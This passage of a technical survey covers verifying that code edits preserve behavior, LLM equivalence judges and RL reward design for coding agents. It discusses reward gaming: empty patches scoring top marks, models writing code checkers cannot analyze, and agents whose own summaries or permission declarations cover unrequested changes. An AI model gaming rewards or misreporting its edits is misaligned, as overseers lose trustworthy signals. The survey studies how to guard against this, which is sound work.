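The method usually needs both versions to make their recursive calls with the same arguments. In one pair of Fibonacci functions, the call with n = 4 leads to calls with 3 and 2 in one version and with 2 and 1 in the other, so the basic method fails. Sayedoff and Strichman solve this by automatically expanding some of the calls until the arguments match. Expanding calls doesn't help if one version sums an array from the front and the other from the back.

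A more flexible approach looks for a *coupling predicate*, a statement that relates the two versions throughout their runs. Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, use two functions that add the whole numbers from 1 to n. In Python they would look like this:

```python
def old(n):
    return 0 if n <= 0 else old(n - 1) + n

def new(n, s):
    return s if n <= 0 else new(n - 1, n + s)
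```

The coupling predicate is new(n, s) = old(n) + s. If n is zero or less, both sides equal s. Otherwise, assuming that the predicate holds for n − 1,

```text
new(n, s) = new(n - 1, n + s)
          = old(n - 1) + n + s
          = old(n) + s
```

Setting s to 0 shows that new(n, 0) always equals old(n). A solver found this predicate by itself in about three seconds. It did not need the general formula n(n + 1)/2, because the proof only has to relate the two versions.

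A similar argument proves that Patch B does not change the result of `parse_price`. On every pass through its loop, `cleaned.lstrip("$")` equals the string that the old code passes to `float`. When the loop ends, `cleaned` has no leading dollar sign, so `cleaned` itself equals that string. Both versions therefore call `float` on the same text and return the same number or raise the same exception. The proof holds for every input string but does not cover running time.

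*SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that works on Boogie, an intermediate language for program verification, so it can support any source language that can be translated into Boogie. The paper lists translators for C, C# and x86 machine code, but Microsoft's *SymDiff* project page offers downloads only for C and Boogie.

### Proving only what a caller can observe

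Many edits deliberately change a function but should not change how some of its callers behave. In an example from Charalambous and colleagues, a C function called `shrink` trims a box but does not reduce its height. The caller `usable_width` reads only the width, so correcting the height should not change its result. However, comparing the entire box before and after the fix would flag the intended change in height.

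Their method describes the old function with a *contract*, which specifies what must hold before a call, what will hold afterward and which variables the function may modify. Here the contract requires the new width to be the old width minus 2 and doesn't constrain the height. A verifier proves that the old function satisfies the contract, then checks that the new function gives the same width as every result the contract allows. If the contract doesn't constrain the width enough, the check can raise a false alarm but never produce a false proof.

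Programmers rarely write contracts, so a language model proposes them. A wrong proposal doesn't harm the proof because the verifier rejects it and gives the model a trace of what went wrong. On 51 small C programs, averaging about 20 lines, the three models produced contracts that passed the verifier for 36 to 40 programs. Kimi K2.6 did best, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. These figures don't measure how often the tool proved two versions equivalent.

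The comparison step produced no false proofs among the pairs it decided in EqBench-C, a set of 272 pairs of C programs. It also found nine pairs that the set's creators had wrongly labeled as equivalent. Like most such tools, it assumes that both versions finish running.

### What gets in the way in Python and JavaScript

Most of these tools handle small functions on numbers in C or Java. Felsing and colleagues' method requires deterministic programs on integers, and Badihi and colleagues excluded 14 methods that used strings or arrays because the underlying software did not fully support them. Ordinary Python and JavaScript code uses strings and lists heavily, which is one of several difficulties in applying these tools to it.

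**Dynamic types.** The proof for `total >= 51` holds only for integers. Python also accepts 50.5, for which the old version charges nothing and the new version charges $5. In JavaScript, ordinary numbers can always have a fractional part, so the edit is safe only if every caller passes whole numbers. A Python class can also define its own comparison, so the meaning of `>=` depends on the object.

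Much of a program's work happens in libraries, often in compiled code that the tool cannot analyze. If both versions make the same library call with the same arguments, the tool can use a placeholder for the call. But if an edit replaces one library call with another, or a loop with a call to `sum`, someone has to describe what the library function does, and a mistake in that description can make the proof wrong.

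**Objects in memory.** Two variables can refer to the same list, so a change made through one is visible through the other. Strichman and Godlin encountered a related problem with pointers in C. The two versions of a program store their data at different addresses, so the tool cannot compare pointers directly and has to check whether the structures they point to match.

The tool can handle input and output by assuming that both versions of the code receive the same responses, rather than replaying recorded ones. But it must then also prove that both versions send the same requests, usually in the same order.

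Floating-point numbers cause subtler errors. The edit that replaced `int(n / k)` with `n // k` doesn't change the result for positive numbers in ordinary arithmetic, so a solver that uses ordinary arithmetic would prove it safe despite the rounding error. A proof applies to the solver's model of the program, which may not match what the computer does.

In these languages, proofs are therefore most practical for small helper functions that take numbers or true-or-false values and have no side effects. Discount rules and permission checks often have this form. It also helps to check that real callers pass only the types the proof assumes, for example by recording argument types while the test suite runs.

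### Where equivalence checking is routine

Compilers rewrite code constantly and are supposed to preserve its behavior. Proving an entire compiler correct is extremely hard, but checking each rewrite, called *translation validation*, is easier. For example, Alive2 uses a solver to compare code in the LLVM compiler framework before and after an optimization, unrolling loops up to a bound. It requires the optimized code to match the original only where the language defines what the original does.

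When such checks run at scale, sorting through the failures becomes a separate task. Lahiri, Sinha and Hawblitzel (2016), in *Automatic Rootcausing for Program Equivalence Failures in Binaries*, report that the same alarm can appear in hundreds of test programs.

Chip designers also routinely check whether two versions of a circuit behave the same. Strichman and Godlin note that this is usually easier in practice than proving that a circuit has a desired property. Circuits suit the method because they have a fixed number of wires and memory cells, whereas a program can create new objects as it runs.

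### Language models as equivalence judges

A language model can give an opinion on whether any two programs are equivalent, even in languages that no verifier supports. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate these opinions are on 2,400 pairs of programs in Python, C, x86-64 assembly and CUDA, a language for graphics processors. Each of its six categories has 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The prompt defined equivalence for the category and asked for a yes or no.

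| How the pairs differ | Mean accuracy of 17 models | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python, renamed variables | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Python, different algorithms | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Python, both | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| x86-64, optimized instructions | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| CUDA, reorganized computation | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| C, removed code | 47.9% | 68.8% |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall accuracy, at 78.0%. The C pairs came from a tool that removed either code that had no effect or code that did, so judging them is similar to checking an edit. They averaged 541 lines, compared with 14 for the assembly pairs. Showing the models a few solved examples or asking them to reason step by step barely changed the results.

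The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models are, but the pattern of errors is more informative. On the CUDA pairs, o3-mini recognized 90.5% of the different programs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It usually called heavily reorganized programs different, whether or not they were. The 90.5% may overstate its ability to detect differences, because Li and colleagues made the different CUDA pairs by combining code from unrelated programs.

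o3-mini correctly classified one pair of CUDA programs as equivalent. Li and colleagues then deleted a line that made threads wait for each other, which introduced a race condition, but o3-mini still classified the programs as equivalent. It made the same mistake when they deleted a different synchronization step. When given a hint that synchronization was missing, it identified both errors.

Newer results are also mixed. The models in Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing study did far better on small alterations than on separately written solutions, so a judge's error rate on one kind of edit does not reliably predict its error rate on another.

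A language model's verdict is not a proof, even if the model is usually accurate. When o3-mini called a pair of CUDA programs equivalent, it was wrong about a quarter of the time (19 of 74 pairs, calculated from its accuracy rates), and a "yes" doesn't show whether it is correct. A solver's proof can also be wrong if the solver has a bug or its model of the language is inaccurate, but the proof rests on stated, checkable assumptions and covers every input in the domain.

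A model's answer is more useful if another program can verify it. If the model predicts that two versions differ, it can propose an input on which they should differ, and running both versions on that input shows whether they do. If it predicts that they are equivalent, it can propose a contract or a coupling predicate for a verifier to check.

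## Telling requested differences from unrequested ones

Every method that compares new code with old also reports the change that someone asked for. If the instruction is "Round total to two decimals", a fuzzer could find hundreds of differences in `total` and `invoice`, nearly all requested, and a single unrequested one in `parse_price`. To tell them apart, someone can declare in advance what may change, compare the edit with a patch known to be good, or have a language model judge each difference against the instruction.

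### Declaring what may change

The simplest declaration lists the functions whose behavior may change. For the invoice module, the list would include `total` and `invoice` but not `parse_price`. This catches Patch A on `parse_price("")`, but it allows every change in `invoice`, including the one that makes an item with a blank price free.

A narrower declaration also restricts the inputs, so that a result may change only if the old one had more than two decimals. The strictest kind derives the new result from the old one:

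```python
def run(version, name, *args):
    try:
        return "returned", getattr(version, name)(*args)
    except Exception as error:
        return "raised", type(error).__name__

def expected(name, old_result):
    kind, value = old_result
    if kind == "returned" and name == "total":
        return kind, round(value, 2)
    if kind == "returned" and name == "invoice":
        amount = float(value.removeprefix("Total: "))
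        return kind, f"Total: {round(amount, 2)}"
    return old_result

def unrequested(name, *args):
    wanted = expected(name, run(old, name, *args))
    return repr(run(new, name, *args)) != repr(wanted)
```

The table shows how the three declarations treat the differences from Patch A, along with a faulty patch that rounds 8.0625 up to 8.07.

| Difference | By function | By function and input | By expected result |
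|---|---|---|---|
| `total`: 8.0625 becomes 8.06 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `invoice`: 8.0625 becomes 8.06 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `parse_price("")`: error becomes 0.0 | reported | reported | reported |
| `invoice(["$5.00", ""])`: error becomes 5.0 | allowed | reported | reported |
| `total`: 8.0625 becomes 8.07 | allowed | allowed | reported |

The strictest declaration also reports a patch that does nothing, because `total` would still return 8.0625.

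Stricter declarations are harder to get right. The code above raises a false alarm on `invoice([])`. The sum of an empty list is the integer 0, so both the old code and a correct patch print "Total: 0". The declaration converts that 0 to a decimal number and expects "Total: 0.0". Comparing the amounts as numbers would fix this but would miss changes in formatting.

An agent that writes the declaration after editing can list its own side effects as permitted, so it is safer to finalize the declaration before the edit.

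*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to declare what a pull request should preserve, change or add. The model reads the title, description, discussion and linked issues, then writes the declaration as assertions. The tool puts the old and new versions of the changed function into one program and checks the assertions on chosen inputs. If they all hold, the model extends them to more inputs and edge cases. If one fails, the model assesses whether the code or the assertion is wrong.

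A pull request to marshmallow was meant to make it accept file addresses without a host name, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`. The first assertions, which all held, checked that valid web addresses still pass, invalid ones still fail, and such file addresses now pass. The model then tried an address that began with `FILE:` in capitals, and the patched code rejected it. The old code had rejected it too, so a plain comparison of the two versions would have shown no difference for this address.

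The tool handles only pull requests that change exactly one function, and it assumes that the old version was correct.

### Comparing with a reference patch

If a trusted patch for the same request exists, the edit can be compared with that patch instead of the old code. Both contain the requested change, so it doesn't show up as a difference. In the example, the trusted patch would be the one-line replacement in `total`. Patch B matches it on every call in the first section's table, and Patch A differs only on the blank prices.

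This works mainly for benchmarks and for training tasks taken from project histories.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three coding agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark had accepted all of them, but it runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran every test file in each project, 7.8% of the patches failed.

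They then built PatchDiff, which searches for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other:

1. Run the project's tests and record which calls lead to the functions that either patch changed.
2. Choose up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code by the shortest routes.
3. Show a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and ask it for tests that tell the patches apart.
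4. Run each candidate test 20 times with each patch. Keep it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. Of these patches, 82.7% had passed the developers' full test suite.

A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not determine whether the other 51 were correct. From this they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' reported success rates by a little over 6 percentage points. The agents are from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

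Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, and 3 contained changes unrelated to the issue. Another 6 fixed the issue only for some inputs, and 2 contained plain coding errors. Only the first two groups, 14 patches, are clearly unintended behavior changes.

One of the patches that broke something resembles Patch A. In SymPy, a mathematics library, creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed under a certain setting, with an error that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but the agent disabled the check whenever that setting was active, so the library accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

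A correct patch can differ from the reference because the reference includes changes that the issue never mentioned, which explains two of the four patches judged correct. In the other two, the test was invalid. A test can be invalid if, for example, it uses an input for which the program's expected behavior is unspecified.

The reference patch can also be wrong. Another SymPy issue concerned the comma that Python needs in a tuple with one item. The developers' patch adds a comma to every tuple, so it writes an empty one as `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The agent's patch leaves empty tuples alone, but an automatic comparison would count this difference against the agent.

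In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from a change that the agent made and the developers did not, such as extra handling for a special case. Only 4 patches lacked a change that the developers had made.

### Asking a language model about each difference

For most edits, the only statement of what should change is the text that came with the request. Testora, as Pradel explains in *Testora* (2025), the latest version of the paper on the tool, uses that text to classify differences as intended or unintended. It works as follows:

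1. Skip pull requests that change only documentation or tests, and those that change more than three source files.
2. Give a language model the names of the changed functions and the diff. Ask for ten tests of normal use and ten of corner cases, once with the full diff and once with only the source code changes.
3. Build the old and new versions in separate containers, run every test on both and compare the output.
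4. Discard tests that fail in both versions and differences that disappear on a second run. Shorten the remaining tests by deleting lines from the end for as long as the difference remains.
5. Give a model the test, both outputs, the diff, the documentation of the functions in the test, and everything the developers wrote about the change. Ask it to classify the difference.

In the last step, Testora uses the model to check five things about each difference. It reports the difference only if it is noteworthy and not caused by randomness, the test uses only public functions and inputs that the documentation allows, and the new output contradicts the developer's intent.

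A pull request to SciPy was supposed to let an entropy function accept more kinds of arrays, but it also changed the result for one list of numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the description suggested a new formula, so Testora reported the change. Another SciPy pull request changed the last digits of a result, but Testora did not report it because the pull request was described as improving precision.

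Pradel tested the classifier on 164 hand-labeled differences, 139 intended and 25 unintended. The July 2025 revision of the paper reports a precision of 55% and a recall of 67% with GPT-4o-mini, the default model. So nearly half the differences the classifier flagged as unintended were intended, and it missed a third of the unintended ones.

In an earlier version of the paper, with slightly different figures (58% and 60%), the extra questions raised precision but lowered recall. When the model answered only whether the difference was intended, precision was 24% and recall was 91%. On the five questions, the larger GPT-4o had higher precision (69%) than GPT-4o-mini but found only 40% of the unintended changes.

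In real use on four Python libraries, Testora found 19 regressions that the projects' own tests had missed. Developers had already fixed 6 of them. Pradel reported the other 13, and the developers confirmed 11 and have fixed 9. Checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes on average, mostly to build the project and run tests, and cost $0.003 in model usage.

Testora also found 11 pull requests that fixed a bug by accident. One was meant to speed up a pandas function, but it also stopped the function from failing on data with missing values. Maintainers may want to know about such changes, if only to mention them in the release notes.

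The invoice module shows where such a classifier could go wrong. The rounded result of `total` plainly matches the instruction. For `invoice`, the model has to infer that the new text follows from the change in `total`, which is easy here but harder when the effect passes through several functions. The empty string is the hardest case because a model could reasonably classify it as an illegal input for `parse_price`, and Testora would then drop the difference. Testora is more likely to keep `invoice(["$5.00", ""])`, since an invoice with a blank line looks like ordinary use.

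Explicit declarations seem to do better. Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru and Testora on 400 pull requests from the same four libraries:

| Tool | Real problems found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuru | 24 | 62% |
| Testora | 7 | 32% |

Of PatchGuru's 39 warnings, 24 were counted as correct, but 7 of those were faults in the documentation rather than the code. If only faults in the code count, 17 of the 39 were correct, or 44%. PatchGuru took 8.9 minutes and cost $0.07 per pull request. Nobody knows how many problems the 400 pull requests contain, so the comparison does not give either tool's recall.

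*DIVE* combines the two approaches. It starts from PatchGuru's assertions, then searches for inputs on which the versions behave differently and classifies each difference as an intended change or a regression.

### Catching tests at Meta

Becker and colleagues call a test a *weak catch* if it passes on the parent revision (the code before the change) and fails on the proposed change, and a *strong catch* if the failure also reveals a real bug. A weak catch could just as well come from a requested change as from a bug, so most of the work is telling the two apart.

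The system runs overnight on changes from the previous day that a separate model has flagged as risky. It generates tests in two of the ways described earlier, one that treats the change as a bug and one that starts from the change's purpose. It infers the purpose from only the code, the title and the summary.

Two kinds of filter then score each weak catch. One is a set of rules that look for known patterns in the test, the change and the failure log. A failure is probably a false alarm if a server was down, if the test mocks another component incorrectly, or if the test requires a specific number of calls to some function. Other patterns make a real bug more likely, such as a value switching from true to false when nobody edited the expression behind it, or behavior changing in an edit that the author describes as refactoring.

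The other filter is a group of language models that read the test, its failure, the change and the change's inferred purpose, and rate how likely the failure is to be unexpected. Becker and colleagues reviewed 600 weak catches by hand and found that discarding those with the lowest ratings would save about 70% of the reviewing. More than 98% of the discarded catches were false alarms. However, they point out that nearly all weak catches are false alarms, so a filter that rejected everything would do about as well on this measure.

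The evidence that the filters identify real bugs is mixed. Changes that reviewers rejected should contain more bugs than those they accepted. For tests that treated the change as a bug, the filters scored rejected changes as more suspicious. For tests based on the change's purpose, most comparisons showed no significant difference. The rules and the models also agreed little more often than chance, which could mean that they detect different things or that some of the scores are noise.

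People made the final decision. Engineers confirmed 8 bugs among the 41 catches reported to them. Four would have caused serious failures in production, two led engineers to add protective code, and in the other two cases the authors abandoned the change.

Four out of five of these messages were therefore false alarms, but engineers could dismiss one within a few minutes. They read a description of the change in behavior and said whether they expected it, instead of debugging a test. In a similar message for Patch A, an engineer might read that a blank price used to stop the invoice and now counts as zero. Anyone who had asked only for rounding could immediately say whether they expected that change.

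### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 5% of edits contain an unintended change, and that a detector catches 70% of these but also raises an alarm on 10% of the harmless edits. For 1,000 edits:

```text
with an unintended change:     50 edits,  0.70 × 50  = 35 alarms
without one:                  950 edits,  0.10 × 950 = 95 alarms

share of alarms that are right = 35 / (35 + 95) ≈ 27%
```

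Harmless edits are so much more common than harmful ones that even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms are false. The table shows how the share of false alarms depends on each number.

| Edits with an unintended change | Recall | False alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 70% | 2% | 65% |

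Cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 27% to 65%, whereas perfect recall would raise it only to 34%. Reducing false alarms is therefore the better first step toward trustworthy alarms.

Testora's precision and recall on the 164 labeled differences imply that it flagged about 10% of the others along with the unintended ones. More than half of its alarms were correct because 15% of the differences were unintended. If the share were 5%, only about 26% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Precision measured on one collection of edits can therefore be badly off for another.

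The calculation also treats each edit as a single case, but a differential test may find many differences in one edit. If a model judges ten requested differences and has an independent 10% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The true figure would be lower because errors on similar differences would tend to occur together. Grouping differences by cause first still helps, because the model then judges the rounding in `total` once rather than for every price.

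Alarms that are right 27% of the time can still be useful if a person can check them quickly, as at Meta. In training, no one dismisses the false alarms, so each one lowers the reward for a correct edit.

An edit is also less likely to contain an unintended change if the detector raises no alarm. In the first calculation, the detector raises no alarm on 870 edits, and 15 of those (1.7%) contain an unintended change, compared with 5% before the check.

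### When the instruction is vague

All of these methods rely on the request having one meaning. People could disagree in several ways about even a seemingly clear request, such as "Round total to two decimals."

The request might refer to the function `total` or only to the total printed for the customer. If it means only the printed total, `total` should still return 8.0625, and both patches have unintentionally changed what it returns. This could affect other code that adds totals together. Three totals of 8.0625 add up to 24.1875, which rounds to 24.19, but three rounded totals add up to 24.18.

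"Two decimals" might also mean the invoice should print "7.50" rather than "7.5", which neither patch does. Python's `round` also turns 0.125 into 0.12, because it rounds exact ties to the even digit, but many shops would expect 0.13.

Requests in real projects leave more behavior unspecified. Wang and colleagues could not classify 51 patches, 66% of their sample, even though they had the issue, the developers' patch and a test that showed the difference. They note that issue statements in SWE-bench Verified are often under-specified, although OpenAI had people screen the tasks for quality. Forcing such cases into "intended" or "unintended" would make a detector's accuracy look more certain than it is. It is more honest to include a label for unclear cases, have two people label the same differences separately, and report how often they agree.

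More context can settle some of these cases. In the marshmallow example, the linked issue stated outright that file addresses without a host name should pass, but the pull request's description did not. PatchGuru reads linked issues for this reason.

A coding agent, though, writes some of the context. If the agent described Patch A as "Round totals and handle blank prices", a judge that relied on this description would classify the change to `parse_price` as intended. The judge should therefore work from what the user wrote and treat the agent's summary as a claim to check.

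A checker can often judge a difference without choosing one reading of the request. It can list the reasonable readings and report a difference as unintended only if none of them permits it. It would then ask the user about the rounded result of `total`, but report the empty-string difference as unintended, because no reasonable reading of an instruction to round totals lets a blank price count as zero.

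## Turning the checks into training rewards

Some checks that work well for reviewing a single edit make poor training rewards. A reinforcement learning run may score a hundred thousand edits with nobody to clarify what an instruction meant or dismiss a false alarm, and every score changes the model, even when it is wrong.

### What a reward has to do

Training computes the reward very often, so the reward has to be fast to compute. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent on batches of 64 issues with eight attempts at each, or 512 patches per training step and 102,400 over 200 steps. The table shows that number multiplied by running times from the earlier sections.

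| Check | Time per edit | Machine time for 102,400 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests, mostly small Python projects | 16–17 seconds | about 470 hours |
| Interface comparison, a very large Rust package | 8 seconds | about 230 hours |
| Fuzzing a self-contained program (DIFUZZI) | up to 60 seconds | up to 1,700 hours |
| Model-written tests for a large library (DiffTestGen) | 16 minutes | about 27,300 hours |
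| Finding a coupling predicate for a tiny function | 3 seconds | about 85 hours |

The programs differ too much for a close comparison, but the slowest check clearly takes far longer than the others. Patches can be checked in parallel, but each training step still has to wait until its last patch is checked. Even with 512 machines, a 16-minute check would add about 53 hours to the run. The monetary cost matters less, at about $100 for the existing tests and $4,100 for DiffTestGen.

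A reward also has to distinguish between outputs for the same prompt. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts get the same score.

False alarms do more harm in training than in code review. If a check wrongly flags 10% of harmless edits, it has a 57% chance of flagging at least one in a group of eight. When all eight edits are correct, false alarms are the only source of differences in their rewards, so training pushes the model away from a correct edit. This happens more often as the model improves, because more groups are entirely correct.

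The reward must also be hard to game. Training reinforces whatever raises the number, including tricks that the designer did not foresee.

### How the four checks measure up

Existing tests are the usual choice. They are fast and their results are easy to interpret, but each project first needs an environment in which they run. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, tried to build one for each of 729 Python projects. Of these, 614 built, 476 got as far as running tests, and only 306 met all the requirements, which included a test suite with no failures. The language model that helped with repairs cost $11.38 in total. The main drawback was that they could not use 58% of the projects.

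Interface comparison is fast and deterministic, but most edits change no signatures, so the edits in most groups would get the same score. It therefore works better as a penalty for unrequested public names than as the main score. Checks that do not run the code can still be useful in training. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), rewards from such checks often made training more stable than rewards from running tests. That study tested diffusion models, which refine a whole text in stages, on writing new code.

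Differential testing can distinguish between outputs that existing tests score the same, because it can try inputs those tests don't contain. But it also detects the changes the task requested, so the reward must separate these from unintended ones. A classifier like Testora's, which is wrong about nearly half the differences it flags, would penalize many correct edits. Specifying the allowed changes once for each task, before training, avoids this.

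An equivalence checker can return "unknown", and the reward function has to assign that result a score. If "unknown" scores zero, the model may learn to write only code that the checker can handle, for example by avoiding loops. If "unknown" scores the same as a proof of equivalence, the model may learn to write code that the checker cannot analyze.

### Scoring the two patches

Two simple preservation rewards use the tests that passed before the edit. The first is 0 if any of those tests now fails and 1 otherwise. The second is the share of them that still pass. The table shows both rewards for the patches from the invoice example, first with the three existing tests and then with 20 added inputs for `parse_price`, one of which is the empty string.

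| Tests | Reward | Patch A | Patch B | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 existing | zero for any regression | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 existing | share passed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 existing, 20 added | zero for any regression | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 existing, 20 added | share passed | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of formula makes no difference with the existing tests, because none of them detects the change. Adding inputs is usually a better first step in improving a preservation reward than adjusting the formula.

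With the added inputs, the two rewards give Patch A very different scores, but they may train the model in the same way. GRPO usually divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. In a group that contains only copies of Patch A and Patch B, this cancels the size of the gap between their scores, so scores of 0.96 and 1 have the same effect as scores of 0 and 1. The size of the gap matters once the group contains other kinds of output.

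### Why preservation needs a task check

An empty patch gets the maximum score in every row of the table. Adding more inputs cannot fix this, because the expected results come from the old code. A model rewarded only for preserving behavior would learn to leave the code unchanged.

For most edits, fail-to-pass tests solve the problem. Refactoring and migration are harder, because there the request is to change the code without changing what it does, so no test of behavior can fail first. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, measured how much this matters. They asked agents to move 20 whole projects to a different language, framework, platform or build system. A language model then audited whether the migration had happened, and a fixed suite compared the result's behavior with the original's. The 520 runs divide as follows:

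| | Passed every behavior check | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the migration audit | 88 | 252 |
| Failed the migration audit | 30 | 150 |

A reward based on the behavior suite alone would have given full marks to 118 runs, but in 30 of these the agent had not completed the migration. A reward based on the audit alone would have accepted 340 runs, of which 252 broke something.

Ebrahimi and colleagues built both kinds of check into RefactorForge, a pipeline that produces training examples of refactoring. If the task is to rename a function, a generated fail-to-pass test checks that the source code contains the new name, that the old one is gone and that the references match. The project's own tests check that behavior hasn't changed. A teacher model attempted 5,704 such tasks without seeing the grading tests, and 4,889 of its solutions passed both checks.

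RefactorForge uses the checks to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them, rather than as a reward. Mistakes in the checks do less harm in fine-tuning. A false alarm only discards a good example, whereas in reinforcement learning it can teach the model to avoid a correct edit. After a further filter for quality, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a 92-billion-parameter model on 4,572 examples, and its success rate on a refactoring benchmark rose from 43% to 61%.

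Speed can also serve as the task check. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that rewrites the output of a C compiler. The reward combines correctness on test cases with speed relative to the compiler's optimized code, so the model gains no speed by returning that code unchanged. The trained model's programs passed 96.0% of the tests and ran 1.47 times as fast as the compiler's optimized code on average.

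### All-or-nothing rewards

The simplest way to combine the two checks is to require everything:

```text
R = 1   if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes
R = 0   otherwise
```

KAT-Coder-V2.5, a coding agent, uses this rule for the largest part of its reward. According to the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the full core score requires both kinds of test to pass, so an agent cannot earn it by fixing the bug and breaking something else.

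The complete reward is less strict. It subtracts points for faults such as malformed tool calls, and it gives a failed run some credit for finding the right files and for each fail-to-pass or pass-to-pass test that passes. An agent that edited nothing could still earn part of this credit, because it would pass all the pass-to-pass tests. Counting only fail-to-pass tests in failed runs would remove that incentive. A second model also judges how the agent worked, including whether it skipped regression tests after a fix.

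Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, make the penalty for regressions explicit. They train a model called the Fixer to repair faulty solutions to programming puzzles. It receives the puzzle, a faulty program and one test that the program fails. The reward for its first repair is:

```text
R1 = 0   if the repaired program still fails that test
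R1 = 0   if it fails any test that the faulty program passed
R1 = 1   otherwise
```

Under this rule, a repair that fixes only one of a program's three bugs can earn full marks as long as it breaks nothing else, whereas the KAT-Coder rule requires the repair to fix every failing test.

A second model, the Auditor, then reads the repaired program and writes a test meant to expose a remaining bug. The Fixer tries again, with this test as a hint, and a different reward applies:

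```text
R2 = 0                       if any test that used to pass now fails
R2 = min(1, 0.1 × n) + a     otherwise
```

Here n is the number of hidden tests that pass for the first time, and a is 1 if the program now passes all of them and 0 if not. A repair that gets four more tests to pass scores 0.4, or 1.4 if all the hidden tests now pass. A repair that gets twelve more to pass but breaks one scores zero.

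The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average success rate to 34.66%, a relative 37.7% above that of an untrained 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The gain also reflects the Auditor and earlier training on predicting program output, so it does not measure the effect of the regression rule alone.

This rule suits puzzles unusually well because each puzzle has a trusted reference solution and fixed requirements. In an ordinary project, if one obsolete test stays in the set, every correct patch scores zero and only patches that ignore the request avoid the regression penalty.

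### Partial credit

All-or-nothing rewards give a nearly perfect patch the same score as a useless one, and on hard tasks every attempt may score zero. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give partial credit, but Xu and colleagues found that it made training collapse. The model's validation score fell below its starting level and stayed there.

Xu and colleagues trace the collapse to how tests are distributed. In most of their tasks, pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests, so an edit that breaks shared code can make dozens of tests fail, while doing what the issue asks may make only one or two more pass. To measure the imbalance, they compared patches with the unedited repository by counting groups of related tests, treating a group as passing only if all its tests passed. With the raw pass rate as the reward, the average penalty for a net loss of passing groups was 3.71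 times the average reward for a net gain. Attempting the task was therefore not worth the risk, and 58.3% of the positive training signal went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

Rewarding partial success can cause the opposite failure. *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write programs over several turns, avoids a continuous pass-rate reward because models in early experiments learned to keep producing partly correct programs.

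Giving the two kinds of test separate weights helps only if the formula still requires both. The execution reward in *CROCODIL* (2026) adds them up, so a function that builds and that nobody edited would score 0.6 out of 1. A harmonic mean avoids this. If f and p are the shares of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests that pass, then

```text
R = 2fp / (f + p)
```

and an empty patch scores zero because f is zero.

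*CodeLift* instead works out the weights from the attempts themselves. It groups together tests that had the same result on every attempt, and it groups together attempts that had the same result on every test. It then computes:

```text
d(g) = share of attempt groups that fail test group g
w(g) = d(g) / (sum of d over all test groups)
R    = sum of w(g) over the test groups that the patch passes
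```

A hundred tests that always pass or fail together therefore count once, and tests that every attempt passes count for nothing.

Suppose five attempts at the invoice task consist of two copies of Patch B, one of Patch A, one empty patch and one patch with a syntax error. There are 24 tests, made up of the 23 from before and a fail-to-pass test that expects 8.06. The two copies of Patch B form one attempt group, so there are four groups. Two groups fail the empty-string test, two fail the new test, and only the patch with the syntax error fails the other 22. The values of d are 1/2 for the empty-string test, 1/2 for the new test and 1/4 for the other 22, so the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

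| Attempt | Share passed | All-or-nothing | *CodeLift* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch B (two copies) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A | 0.96 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Empty patch | 0.96 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Syntax error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group average | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Under the pass rate, Patch A scores well above average because one attempt did not run. Training would reinforce Patch A about four-fifths as strongly as Patch B, and would reinforce doing nothing as strongly as Patch A. Under the other two rewards, Patch A scores below average, though only slightly with *CodeLift*.

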